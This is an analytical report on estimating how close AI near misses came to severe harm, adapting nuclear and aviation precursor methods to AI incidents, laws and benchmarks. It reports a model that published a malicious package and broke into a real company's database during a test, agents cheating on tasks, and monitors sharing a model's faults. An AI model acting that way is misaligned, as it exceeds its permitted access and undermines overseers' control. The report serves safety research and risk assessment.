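The fourth criterion addresses harm that builds up from many small events. The assessor combines incidents that happened within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days if they involve a similar type of use, and 90 days if different models behaved similarly. The assessor then grades the combined harm. This is useful for harm that has occurred, but it doesn't add up the chances of harm that didn't occur.

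The last criterion, the near-miss gate, results in an alert if two conditions are met: the event would have reached grade 4 or 5 if nobody had averted it, and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries. The first condition grades potential harm, and the second is about how widely the lesson applies. The only reference to closeness is the requirement that the incident was "closely averted", which the framework does not define.

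Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet distinguish near misses where a safeguard worked from those that ended well by chance. In aviation's Event Risk Classification, this difference can change a score fiftyfold. Under the framework, a near miss also can't rank above an alert unless it meets one of the other criteria, however narrow the escape was.

The framework does contain a number between 0 and 1, called *D*, which is easy to mistake for a probability. It is the share of the damage that nobody can reverse, so 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. The overall loss is

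*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is how many there are, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal state. Early in an incident, when nobody knows *D*, the assessor uses the worst value that fits the evidence. This makes sense for deciding whether to call for help, since a mistaken downgrade may be impossible to undo. But it measures potential harm, and a *D* of 1 is just as possible for a remote danger as for a near-certain one.

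### Ten incidents put through the framework

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents and on variations of them.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries; users of the Grok chatbot made sexual images of people without their consent; chatbot users suffered psychological harm; Russia ran an AI-assisted influence campaign; a Russian network planted disinformation for AI systems to learn from |
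| Alert | A platform for AI agents left its database exposed; an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| No action | Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown; an army reportedly used AI to choose targets; OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The exposed database shows most clearly why actual harm is a poor guide to how serious a near miss was. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. They reported the problem, and the platform fixed it within hours. Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5, and only the near-miss gate flagged the event.

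The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and for the Grok images. Users made about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak, some of them of children, but the grade 4 descriptions mostly cover tangible losses. The paper is inconsistent about why this incident was escalated. In one passage the combined harm crossed the severity threshold, but in another it stayed at grade 3 and the incident qualified only because it had spread across borders. The military case is also puzzling, because it was dismissed as out of scope in the test even though the framework excludes no type of use.

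These inconsistencies matter because the people who applied the criteria had also written them. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different results, and they recommend exercises with several groups. The test shows that people can work through the questions on real events, but nobody has yet run such an exercise to see whether two assessors would agree.

### What the law makes reportable

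California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) asks developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". However, its rules on reporting depend mainly on harm that has already occurred. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Event | Does it count without harm? |
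|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them | No, it must cause death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | No |
| A developer loses control of a model | No, it must cause death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The California bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists exclusions, such as harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

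The fourth kind of incident comes closest to a precursor. Like the NRC's ΔCDP, it concerns an increase in risk, but the developer only has to decide whether the increase was material, not estimate its size. The law's reporting deadlines also depend on how close the harm is. Developers normally have 15 days to report, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

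SB 53 also requires developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In the text published by Counsel Stack, these assessments are separate from incident reports. A developer could therefore report the overall risk of its internal use without saying how close any particular event came to disaster.

Based on the published facts, none of Anthropic's four cases seems to meet California's definition. Nobody died or suffered a physical injury, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from the company.

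New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, so an event without harm should count only in similarly narrow circumstances, and the developer won't have to give a probability. The main difference in reporting is the deadline, which will be 72 hours in New York.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Only the last doesn't require a set level of harm. The Act doesn't require anyone to report near misses separately.

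The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, goes somewhat further. Signatories must consider near misses when they review their risks and update their reports on models, but the code doesn't create a separate channel for reporting near misses. Its reporting deadlines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters, which can happen without injuring anyone. Signatories may also have to report harm when it is only reasonably likely that their model caused it, which means judging the probable cause of a known harm rather than how close an event came to causing one.

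Gomez and colleagues object that these laws rely on harm that developers often can't see. A company may know at once that someone has stolen a dangerous model but never learn what the thief did with it. Waiting to confirm a death also means reporting too late to prevent it. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some legal tests, such as whether an event infringed fundamental rights, are hard to apply quickly. The argument for requiring harm is that it gives developers a clearer rule and keeps regulators from receiving huge numbers of minor reports.

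### Reporting near misses in nine industries

Older safety systems suggest some of what AI reporting would need before anyone could weight near misses. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards.

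AI events can be graded by how far they developed. Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, situations that expose the outside world to a hazard, near misses, and harm events. A model that tends to ignore limits is a hazard. Connecting it to the internet exposes the outside world to that hazard, and an attack that fails is a near miss. These stages are ordered much like those in an event tree, but they don't include the probability of moving from one stage to the next.

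Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help people learn from events and hold companies responsible for them. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. This problem is likely to be worse for near misses, since there may be no victim or visible damage to reveal the event if the company stays quiet. One solution is to run separate systems for learning and accountability. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its compulsory rules.

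Comparing several sources can also show how much is missing from the record. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main one. AI databases can't easily produce such a figure because they depend heavily on news stories and volunteers, while developers hold most of the evidence about near misses. In the Anthropic cases, the evidence was in the company's own transcripts for up to seven months before anyone there found it.

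### Rates without weights

Some organisations avoid much of this problem by testing models themselves instead of waiting for reports. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures the percentage of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

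These are rates of behaviour, so they don't measure actual harm, potential harm or how close the behaviour came to catastrophe. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The overall rate counts that deletion the same as a harmless shortcut, so the model with the lowest rate isn't necessarily the safest.

Another of Gray Swan's measurements is closer to what weighting a near miss requires. Gray Swan tested how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, and estimated the chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In an event tree, this would be the failure probability of one barrier. The estimate applies only to attacks like those Gray Swan used, and doesn't measure whether the answer would have enabled someone to make a weapon.

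The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures cheating, specifically how often models break the rules of cybersecurity tests. It uses a language model to check the records and treats the rates as minimum estimates because the checker can miss cases. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if its rate stays the same.

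## Estimating how close an AI near miss came to severe harm

To weight an AI near miss the way the NRC weights a reactor event, an assessor needs an end state, a path from the event to that end state, a list of the barriers that remained, and the probability that each barrier would fail. How much of this information is available depends on whether the danger is misuse by people, an accident in ordinary use, or loss of control, in which developers can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

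| | Misuse | Accidents in deployment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Deaths or losses | Deaths or losses | No agreed definition |
| Path | Well mapped for cyberattacks only | Often visible in the operator's logs | May have no clear start |
| Remaining barriers | Partly outside the developer's view | Mostly known to the operator | Partly known |
| Failure probabilities | Attack tests, expert estimates | Tests, drills, past incidents | Tests in which a model may behave unusually |

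For misuse and accidents, the end state can be a number of deaths or a sum of money. In a 2025 survey, MIT FutureTech gave experts five levels of harm. "Severe" ranges from about 100 deaths to a million, or from $100 million of financial loss to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" starts above a million deaths or at $100 billion, which leaves losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. "Severe" is too wide to be a good end state, because 100 deaths may be far more likely than a million. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as $1 billion of property damage, would work better.

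Loss of control has no agreed end state, so someone assessing an AI near miss could instead estimate the probability of an intermediate state, such as a model running on computers that its developer can't reach, and leave open what would happen next. The NRC does something similar when it calculates the probability of core damage, which may hurt nobody but would normally come before a large release of radiation.

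Paths to severe harm are clearest for cyberattacks, because security specialists share a catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say they know of no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control. An event tree may be the wrong tool for gradual loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that event trees need an identifiable trigger. If a company hands more and more decisions to AI systems over several years, nobody may be able to name the event that started the chain.

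Near misses in deployment are the easiest to weight, because companies can measure most of what determines how close they came to harm. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's customer records and a permission check stops it. The company knows what else stood in the way, perhaps a human approval and a backup. It can test the approval step with fake requests, and its drills show how often restoring the backup fails.

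### Risk models for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why nuclear methods don't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can look up how often a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers fail and combine the figures, but nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. A model may also find ways to fail that its designers never considered, so the paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

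Their method therefore uses causal paths instead of parts. The assessor starts from something the system knows, can do or can access, traces the steps to harm, and then works backwards from the harm to check for missing paths. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, while answering a routine question, the system follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. If somebody caught the planted document before the system used it, the assessor would have to weight the path formed by the remaining steps.

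For each path, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in bands about a factor of ten wide and records the reasons. Such broad bands suit the evidence, but the estimates describe a system before anything has happened. To weight an event, an assessor would have to start from the point it reached on the path and estimate only the rest.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone further towards actual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, which they intend to extend to loss of control. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model has the form

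yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × Pr(success) × damage per success

The probability of success is a chain of steps from the MITRE catalogue, where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ mean that each step succeeds:

Pr(success) = Pr(*s*₁) × Pr(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × Pr(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

A chain like this gives a precursor weight with little extra work. In an invented example, an attack has five steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If defenders catch an attacker who has completed the first three steps, the weight is the product of the last two probabilities, 0.25.

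An assessor can isolate AI's contribution by subtracting the attacker's chance of finishing without AI from the chance with it. If those chances were 0.1 and 0.25, AI added 0.15. The NRC's ΔCDP similarly measures an increase in the probability of core damage. Jackson and colleagues warn that the chance without AI is becoming harder to estimate, because attackers now use AI in ways that investigators can't easily see.

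Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts estimated how much AI would help if it could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. They then discussed and revised their estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts.

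The results implied that the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. These two falls may be artefacts, since Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the language model, which often gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures and so removed some of the very high values.

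In the scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, their probabilities for individual steps differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where some of the language model's estimates were 70% lower than the experts'. A near-miss weight needs only the step probabilities, so it would not depend on the quantities, where agreement was weakest. Agreement doesn't make the probabilities right, though, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

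### Measuring how often a model misbehaves

For barriers inside an AI model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, developers can measure how often the barrier fails by running the model many times and counting failures. But failures may be very rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a behaviour occurs much less than once in n samples on average, a test of n samples will almost always find no cases. A thousand runs without a failure therefore can't show whether the chance of failure is one in a million or one in a trillion.

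*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from a small test by estimating each question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. The researchers ask the model the same question many times, or read the probability directly from the model's internal calculations. A question that the model refused may have a one in 50 chance of getting a dangerous answer.

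The elicitation probability measures how close a single event came to harm, much as time-to-collision does on the road. A developer can repeat a refused request a thousand times to see how often the model complies, whereas nobody can rerun the Duane Arnold storm to see how often the generators fail. A developer can also restart an agent from the middle of a task. When Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped after realising its target was real, the model usually continued the attack. The chance that this barrier would fail was therefore above one half, even though it held in the actual incident.

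Jones and colleagues also forecast how bad the worst question will be once a model has many more users. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability of the most dangerous question to expect among *n*. They use extreme value theory, as road-safety researchers do, and assume that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* come from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. In words, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts:

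| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that stopped after 1,000 questions would probably never see a failure, yet the forecast suggests that wide release would bring one quickly.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and predicted the results for up to 90,000 questions from samples of 100 to 1,000. When they predicted 90,000 from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts for the worst question were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

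A factor of ten is good by the standards of precursor analysis, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the forecasts estimated the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, not the chance that it would give any useful instructions. The test used 90,000 questions, while real products answer billions. The method also assumes future questions resemble the test questions. In a second experiment, on choices such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the forecasts of the worst case were off by only 0.05 on average. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not predict what it does when it can act.

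Finding examples of rare behaviour is still hard. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of something a model rarely does. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, in which researchers run the model until the behaviour appears by chance and then train a copy on those examples. This baseline does not work if the behaviour is too rare to appear at all.

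### What expert surveys can add

Surveys can supply probabilities for the end states directly. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies took no extra precautions, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the risks. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21% without extra precautions and 12% with practical ones.

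These figures offer a rough check on a set of weights, though they can't serve as weights themselves because they aren't conditional on any event. A 21% chance of at least one catastrophe means about 0.24 expected catastrophes in five years. If authorities recorded 1,000 relevant near misses a year, and every catastrophe had to develop from one of them, the average weight would be 0.24/5,000, or about 1 in 21,000. An assessor who routinely gave such events a weight of 0.01 would be predicting 50 catastrophes over the same five years.

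The check can be no more reliable than the survey, whose probabilities Saeri and colleagues describe as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also compare the survey's probabilities with those from forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, since one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million. The average weight could change by a factor of 60 to 2,000, depending on which source and end state the assessor chose.

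### One break-in scored three ways

In the Claude Mythos 5 case, the model published a malicious package in a public repository and then broke into a security company's database. This case shows how much the choice of method matters.

A reasonable guess for the actual harm is grade 2 on MIT FutureTech's scale, the grade for a breach of identifiable data about no more than 1,000 people. A larger breach, up to a million people, would be grade 3. With no such data and less than $10,000 of losses, the grade would be 1. A score like this does little to separate incidents from one another. When *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted driverless-vehicle incidents by severity, 96% of them were negligible or minor.

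The other two scores use a malware outbreak that causes over $1 billion of damage as the end state. For the barrier count, the table applies the European Commission's barriers and weights for aviation to the break-in. The AI counterparts to these barriers are illustrative, since the scheme doesn't cover AI.

| Aviation barrier | Weight | Counterpart in the break-in | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | Test environment cut off from the internet | Failed |
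| Planning | 2 | Checks before the test | Failed |
| Procedures | 3 | Limits on which systems to attack | Failed |
| Situational awareness | 2 | Model recognises real systems | Failed |
| Warning systems | 3 | Repository detects and removes the package | Stopped the event |
| Late recovery | 1 | Victims contain the intrusion | Assumed to remain |
| Protections | 1 | Luck, such as the session running out of time | Assumed to remain |

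The total is 5, which gives a barrier score of 3, so the event counts for a thousandth of the outbreak. But the repository acted only after 15 systems had installed the package, which an assessor could reasonably call late recovery. The total would then be 2 and the score 1, so the same event would count for a tenth of the outbreak, 100 times as much. The Commission's severity letters don't help either, because for security events they depend on possible deaths.

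*Event tree.* The analyst starts from the moment the model published the package. As under the NRC's rule, the analyst treats the failures that occurred as certain but allows that the successes might not have happened. Three barriers remain: the repository removes the package before it spreads widely, the organisations that install it contain the intrusion, and the run ends before the model does large-scale damage. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

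| Assumption | Probability of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Each barrier fails one time in ten, independently | 0.001 |
| Each barrier fails one time in two, independently | 0.125 |
| Each fails one time in ten, and a tenth of failures have a cause that disables all three | About 0.01 |
| Each fails one time in ten, independently, and the outbreak also needs another step with a 1 in 100 chance | 0.00001 |

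In the third row, the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the figure for independent barriers. Such a cause might be a package disguised well enough to get past the repository, the victims and the people watching the test.

The last row adds a step to the path to severe harm. Mythos 5 was trying to complete an exercise and had no obvious reason to cause an outbreak, so large-scale damage might have required somebody else to take over the package. That step cuts the weight to a hundredth of its previous value, about as large a change as raising every barrier's chance of failure from one in ten to one in two.

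The barrier count and the first row both give one in a thousand, but only by coincidence of the chosen numbers. The tree shows more clearly than the barrier count where two assessors disagree. A security specialist could then find out how quickly repositories remove malicious packages, and the developer could restart the model from the transcript to see how often it goes on to cause wider damage.

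### No catastrophe to calibrate on

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check the weights given to AI near misses against an accident record. According to Jackson and colleagues, the near misses that might substitute for that record are poorly documented. They add that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to test it against, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes.

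Defenders of weighting can answer that the nuclear and offshore schemes have much the same problem. A single American core damage accident is consistent with weights that are several times too low or too high, and Norway's offshore industry has had no major accident since 1990 against which to test its weights. Those schemes have years of experience with pumps, valves and leaks, but AI developers can make up some of the difference by testing. If a barrier never fails in 3,000 independent trials, its failure probability is probably below 0.001. A developer might run that many trials in a day, while a nuclear plant that tests an emergency generator monthly would need centuries to start it 3,000 times.

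An assessor can also test the method on a less severe end state. Data breaches costing a million dollars are common enough to count, so the assessor could check whether the weights for that outcome add up to the number observed. Jackson and colleagues support checking parts of a model this way when a full check is impossible. But success with small breaches would be only partial evidence, because a billion-dollar breach has to get past barriers that the small ones never reach.

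### Barriers that share a fault

A developer may use one AI model to do a task and copies of the same model to monitor it. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their errors are independent, both would miss one in a hundred. Exact copies that read the same transcript would both miss almost one in ten, so the second adds very little. A monitor can also share a fault with the model it watches. One of Anthropic's monitors would have accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that its surroundings were simulated.

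Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. But ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related, and an analyst can't estimate that many relationships from thin data.

Nuclear analysts routinely deal with shared causes, and AI developers are better placed to measure them. A developer can show both monitors the same 1,000 known attacks and count how many get past both. If 60 do, the joint failure probability is 0.06, and the developer doesn't have to assume that the monitors fail independently or guess how often a shared cause makes both fail. This test covers only the kinds of attack included in it, so the weight will still omit any fault that every copy shares and no tester has thought of. For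 larger systems, analysts can use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, although the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially.

### Opponents that adapt

Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for weak points, such as the generator with the weakest cooling system, and tries again after failing. A capable model pursuing a goal may do the same. The ASP Program, the best-developed scheme, leaves out security events, so it offers no precedent for estimating this kind of risk. Jones and colleagues also restrict their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

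Repetition is the easier part to handle. If a single attempt gets through with probability *p*, and attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Gray Swan estimated that each attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, the corresponding figures are 5.7% and 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from each failure or keep making the same mistake. Still, the weight given to a blocked attack should depend partly on how many more attempts the attacker could have made.

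To account for attackers who learn and deliberately search for weaknesses, assessors can replace a barrier's average failure rate with its failure rate against a skilled opponent. Developers already hire people to attack their safeguards, and the success rate of the best team after a week is a better input than the rate for ordinary users. If even that seems too optimistic, assessors can assume the barrier offers no protection. Murray and colleagues do this with AI companies' safeguards because, they argue, determined attackers can usually get around them. The resulting weight is an upper limit, which helps in deciding how urgently to respond but would exaggerate the danger from most attackers.

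### An episode or a lasting fault

When a model breaks into a real company during a test, every copy of it may keep the disposition to do so. The danger would then lie more in the model than in the episode, unlike when a reactor loses outside power in a storm, which passes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes this view of loss of control and splits the risk into whether a model's aims diverge from people's intentions, whether it can do harm, and whether it can carry on despite monitoring. All three are properties of the model that last beyond any one event.

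The kitchen's flat battery had the same feature, and the NRC's separate calculation for degraded conditions fits well here. The fault lasts from the model's release until the developer corrects it, and the weight depends on how often the model meets a situation that triggers it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each such situation has a 0.001 chance of ending in severe harm and that copies of the model meet 200 of them before a fix. The weight of the fault is then

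1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The single episode that revealed the fault has a weight of 0.001. Both numbers are correct, but an investigator who wants to know how close the episode came to severe harm needs the smaller one, while a developer deciding whether to withdraw the model needs the larger. Adding them would count the same danger twice. The NRC's rule for a similar overlap, when a reactor trips while equipment is already out of order, is to use the higher figure.

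Some harms don't occur as distinct episodes, so there is no moment at which a barrier held and no near miss to weight. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call these harms "standing conditions" and give the example of psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of such harms and raising the alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

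### Estimates that go out of date

The preliminary score for the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse took two and a half years. In that time, an AI company may have replaced a model and its monitors several times. Attackers and defenders also change their methods, and Murray and colleagues found that data on cybercrime can be out of date after a year. Jackson and colleagues write that most AI risk models describe a single moment and the people who build them lack the resources to keep up.

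It helps to keep the event tree as well as the final number. When a developer releases a new model, it can then rerun the barrier tests and put the new failure rates into the old tree. This gives each event two weights, one for how close it came to severe harm at the time and one for how dangerous it would be today. Norway's offshore regulator does something similar when it applies new weights to every year back to 2000.

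Murray and colleagues designed their models to update more automatically by tying the estimates to an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking ability. A better score leads to a new estimate without another round of interviews. Once AI systems solve every problem in a test, though, their scores can't reflect any further increase in danger. The updates also cover only the attackers' side, because Murray and colleagues haven't modelled how defenders would respond.

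### Ranges, bands, rankings and fixed triggers

If an assessor can't defend a single probability, there are four weaker alternatives.

The least drastic option is to give a range. SaferAI's experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values to show how much the result could vary. For the Mythos 5 case, the illustrative figures run from 0.00001 to 0.125. A range that wide can't justify a particular response, but investigators can use it to decide which question to settle first, which here is whether the model's actions could have led to an outbreak at all.

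Broad bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues are easier to use and discourage arguments over whether a probability is 0.002 or 0.003. They work well when the uncertainty is about as wide as a band. The Mythos 5 range covers about four bands, so an assessor who picked one would hide most of the disagreement.

Rankings avoid probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of damage but the same ranking of which precautions would help most. Nuclear experience also favours rankings, since Minogue trusted the order of the early precursors far more than the accident rate. But the analysts who predicted reactor crews' mistakes sometimes disagreed about the order too. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top event is an emergency or only the worst event of a harmless year.

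Fixed triggers require no estimate at the time of the event. Gomez and colleagues take as their model the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. They argue for such a trigger when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path and the harm. Somebody still has to judge the probability, but does so once, in advance and in public, so the rule can be applied within hours of an event.

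AI companies also have triggers, but theirs apply to models instead of events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' published safety frameworks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. A model that crosses such a threshold gets stronger safeguards whether or not it has come close to causing harm, so the threshold can't be used to grade a near miss.

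Fixed triggers are fast but miss any event that isn't on their list. The Mythos 5 break-in meets none of the three conditions for immediate escalation in the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested. At most, it would produce an alert under the rule for near misses, and only if an assessor decided that the harm could have been severe and that the event was "closely averted". The event tree requires the same judgements about the path and the barriers, but the near-miss rule doesn't make the assessor give a number that others could dispute.

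## Weighted totals as a measure of performance

How accurate a weight needs to be depends on its use. An investigator may use weights to choose which event to look at first, a statistician to follow a trend, and a government to judge an operator or a regulator.

| Use | What the weights need | Error that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | To be right within about a factor of ten, soon after the event | Mistakes in the order of similar events |
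| Following a trend | The same method every year, and enough events | All weights too high or too low by the same factor |
| Judging an operator or regulator | The same method for everyone, enough events for each, and no influence by the party being judged | Very little |

If every weight is three times too high, the error cancels when a statistician divides one year's total by another's, but the total is still three times too high when someone compares it with a fixed limit.

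### Choosing an inspection

After a serious event, the NRC has to decide whether to send extra inspectors before it knows exactly what happened. Under *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), staff check the event against eight criteria, such as several failures in the systems needed to deal with it. If the event meets any of them, an analyst estimates the CCDP. The options range from no additional inspection, through a special inspection and an augmented inspection team, to an incident investigation team. At a CCDP of 10⁻⁵ or more, the regional office has to involve headquarters.

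The scale has five bands, and the middle three each span a factor of ten. The recommended responses overlap, so managers can choose a stronger or weaker one when the estimate is uncertain. A parallel scale uses the probability of a large early release of radioactivity, with limits a tenth as high. A team can be sent without any calculation after some events, such as the plant declaring a site area emergency.

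Rough weights are good enough for this purpose. Hunter's alternative assumptions for the Duane Arnold storm gave CCDPs from 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.8 × 10⁻³, all within the top two bands.

The 2026 revision of the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting and assessing plants, cut routine inspections but does not seem to have changed this rule. The NRC's list of manual chapters still showed the May 2025 reissue of the rule in the summer of 2026, months after the commissioners' vote.

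### Goals based on precursors

The NRC has also used precursors to judge its own performance. Its goal in 1999 was no more than one significant precursor (10⁻³ or above) a year (Travers, 1999, *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*). Such events were then occurring about once every two to three years. At a rate of 0.4 a year, the agency would have met the goal in 94% of years by chance alone. If the rate had doubled, it would still have met the goal in 81% of years, so a single year's result gave very little evidence of whether the rate had changed.

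The current goal is stricter. It allows no significant precursors and no more than one significant adverse trend in industry safety, according to the NRC's *Abnormal Occurrence Reporting* (2025), the policy under which the agency reports significant precursors to Congress. Early this year the NRC was preparing a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, so the goal may change again.

When the limit is zero events above a cutoff, the accuracy of each large weight matters much more. The Duane Arnold storm scored just below the cutoff, so the NRC could have met or missed its goal depending on how reliable an analyst assumed some portable generators to be.

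### Europe's use of aviation scores

EASA uses ERCS scores mainly to compare types of accident. Its Annual Safety Reviews add up the scores of accidents and serious incidents in each key risk area and show the total next to the number of events. This helps EASA decide which areas need attention, but a few high scores can determine the ranking.

The EU's performance scheme for air traffic control has a binding safety target, under a 2019 regulation, for how well air traffic organisations manage safety, which authorities assess with a questionnaire. The scheme monitors the rates of runway incursions and losses of separation between aircraft, but it does not add up ERCS values or limit their total. From 2015 to 2019 it also had targets for the share of events graded with Eurocontrol's Risk Analysis Tool, which rewarded organisations for grading events. A limit on the total score would instead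 reward them for giving low grades.

### How large a change a regulator could detect

A weighted total can reveal little about a trend, as the American record shows. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, two of which carried about 65% of the risk. For a rough calculation, suppose that these figures are the true long-run averages, that precursors occur independently, and that the two large events have equal weights, as do the 72 small ones. If the decade's total is 100, each large event weighs 32.5 and each small one about 0.49.

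Large events would then occur twice a decade on average. Even with the true risk unchanged, about one decade in seven would have none by luck alone, and its total would be around 65% below average. Another one in seven would have at least four, and its total would be roughly 65% or more above average.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of events, the number of equally weighted events that would give an equally precise total:

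effective number = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

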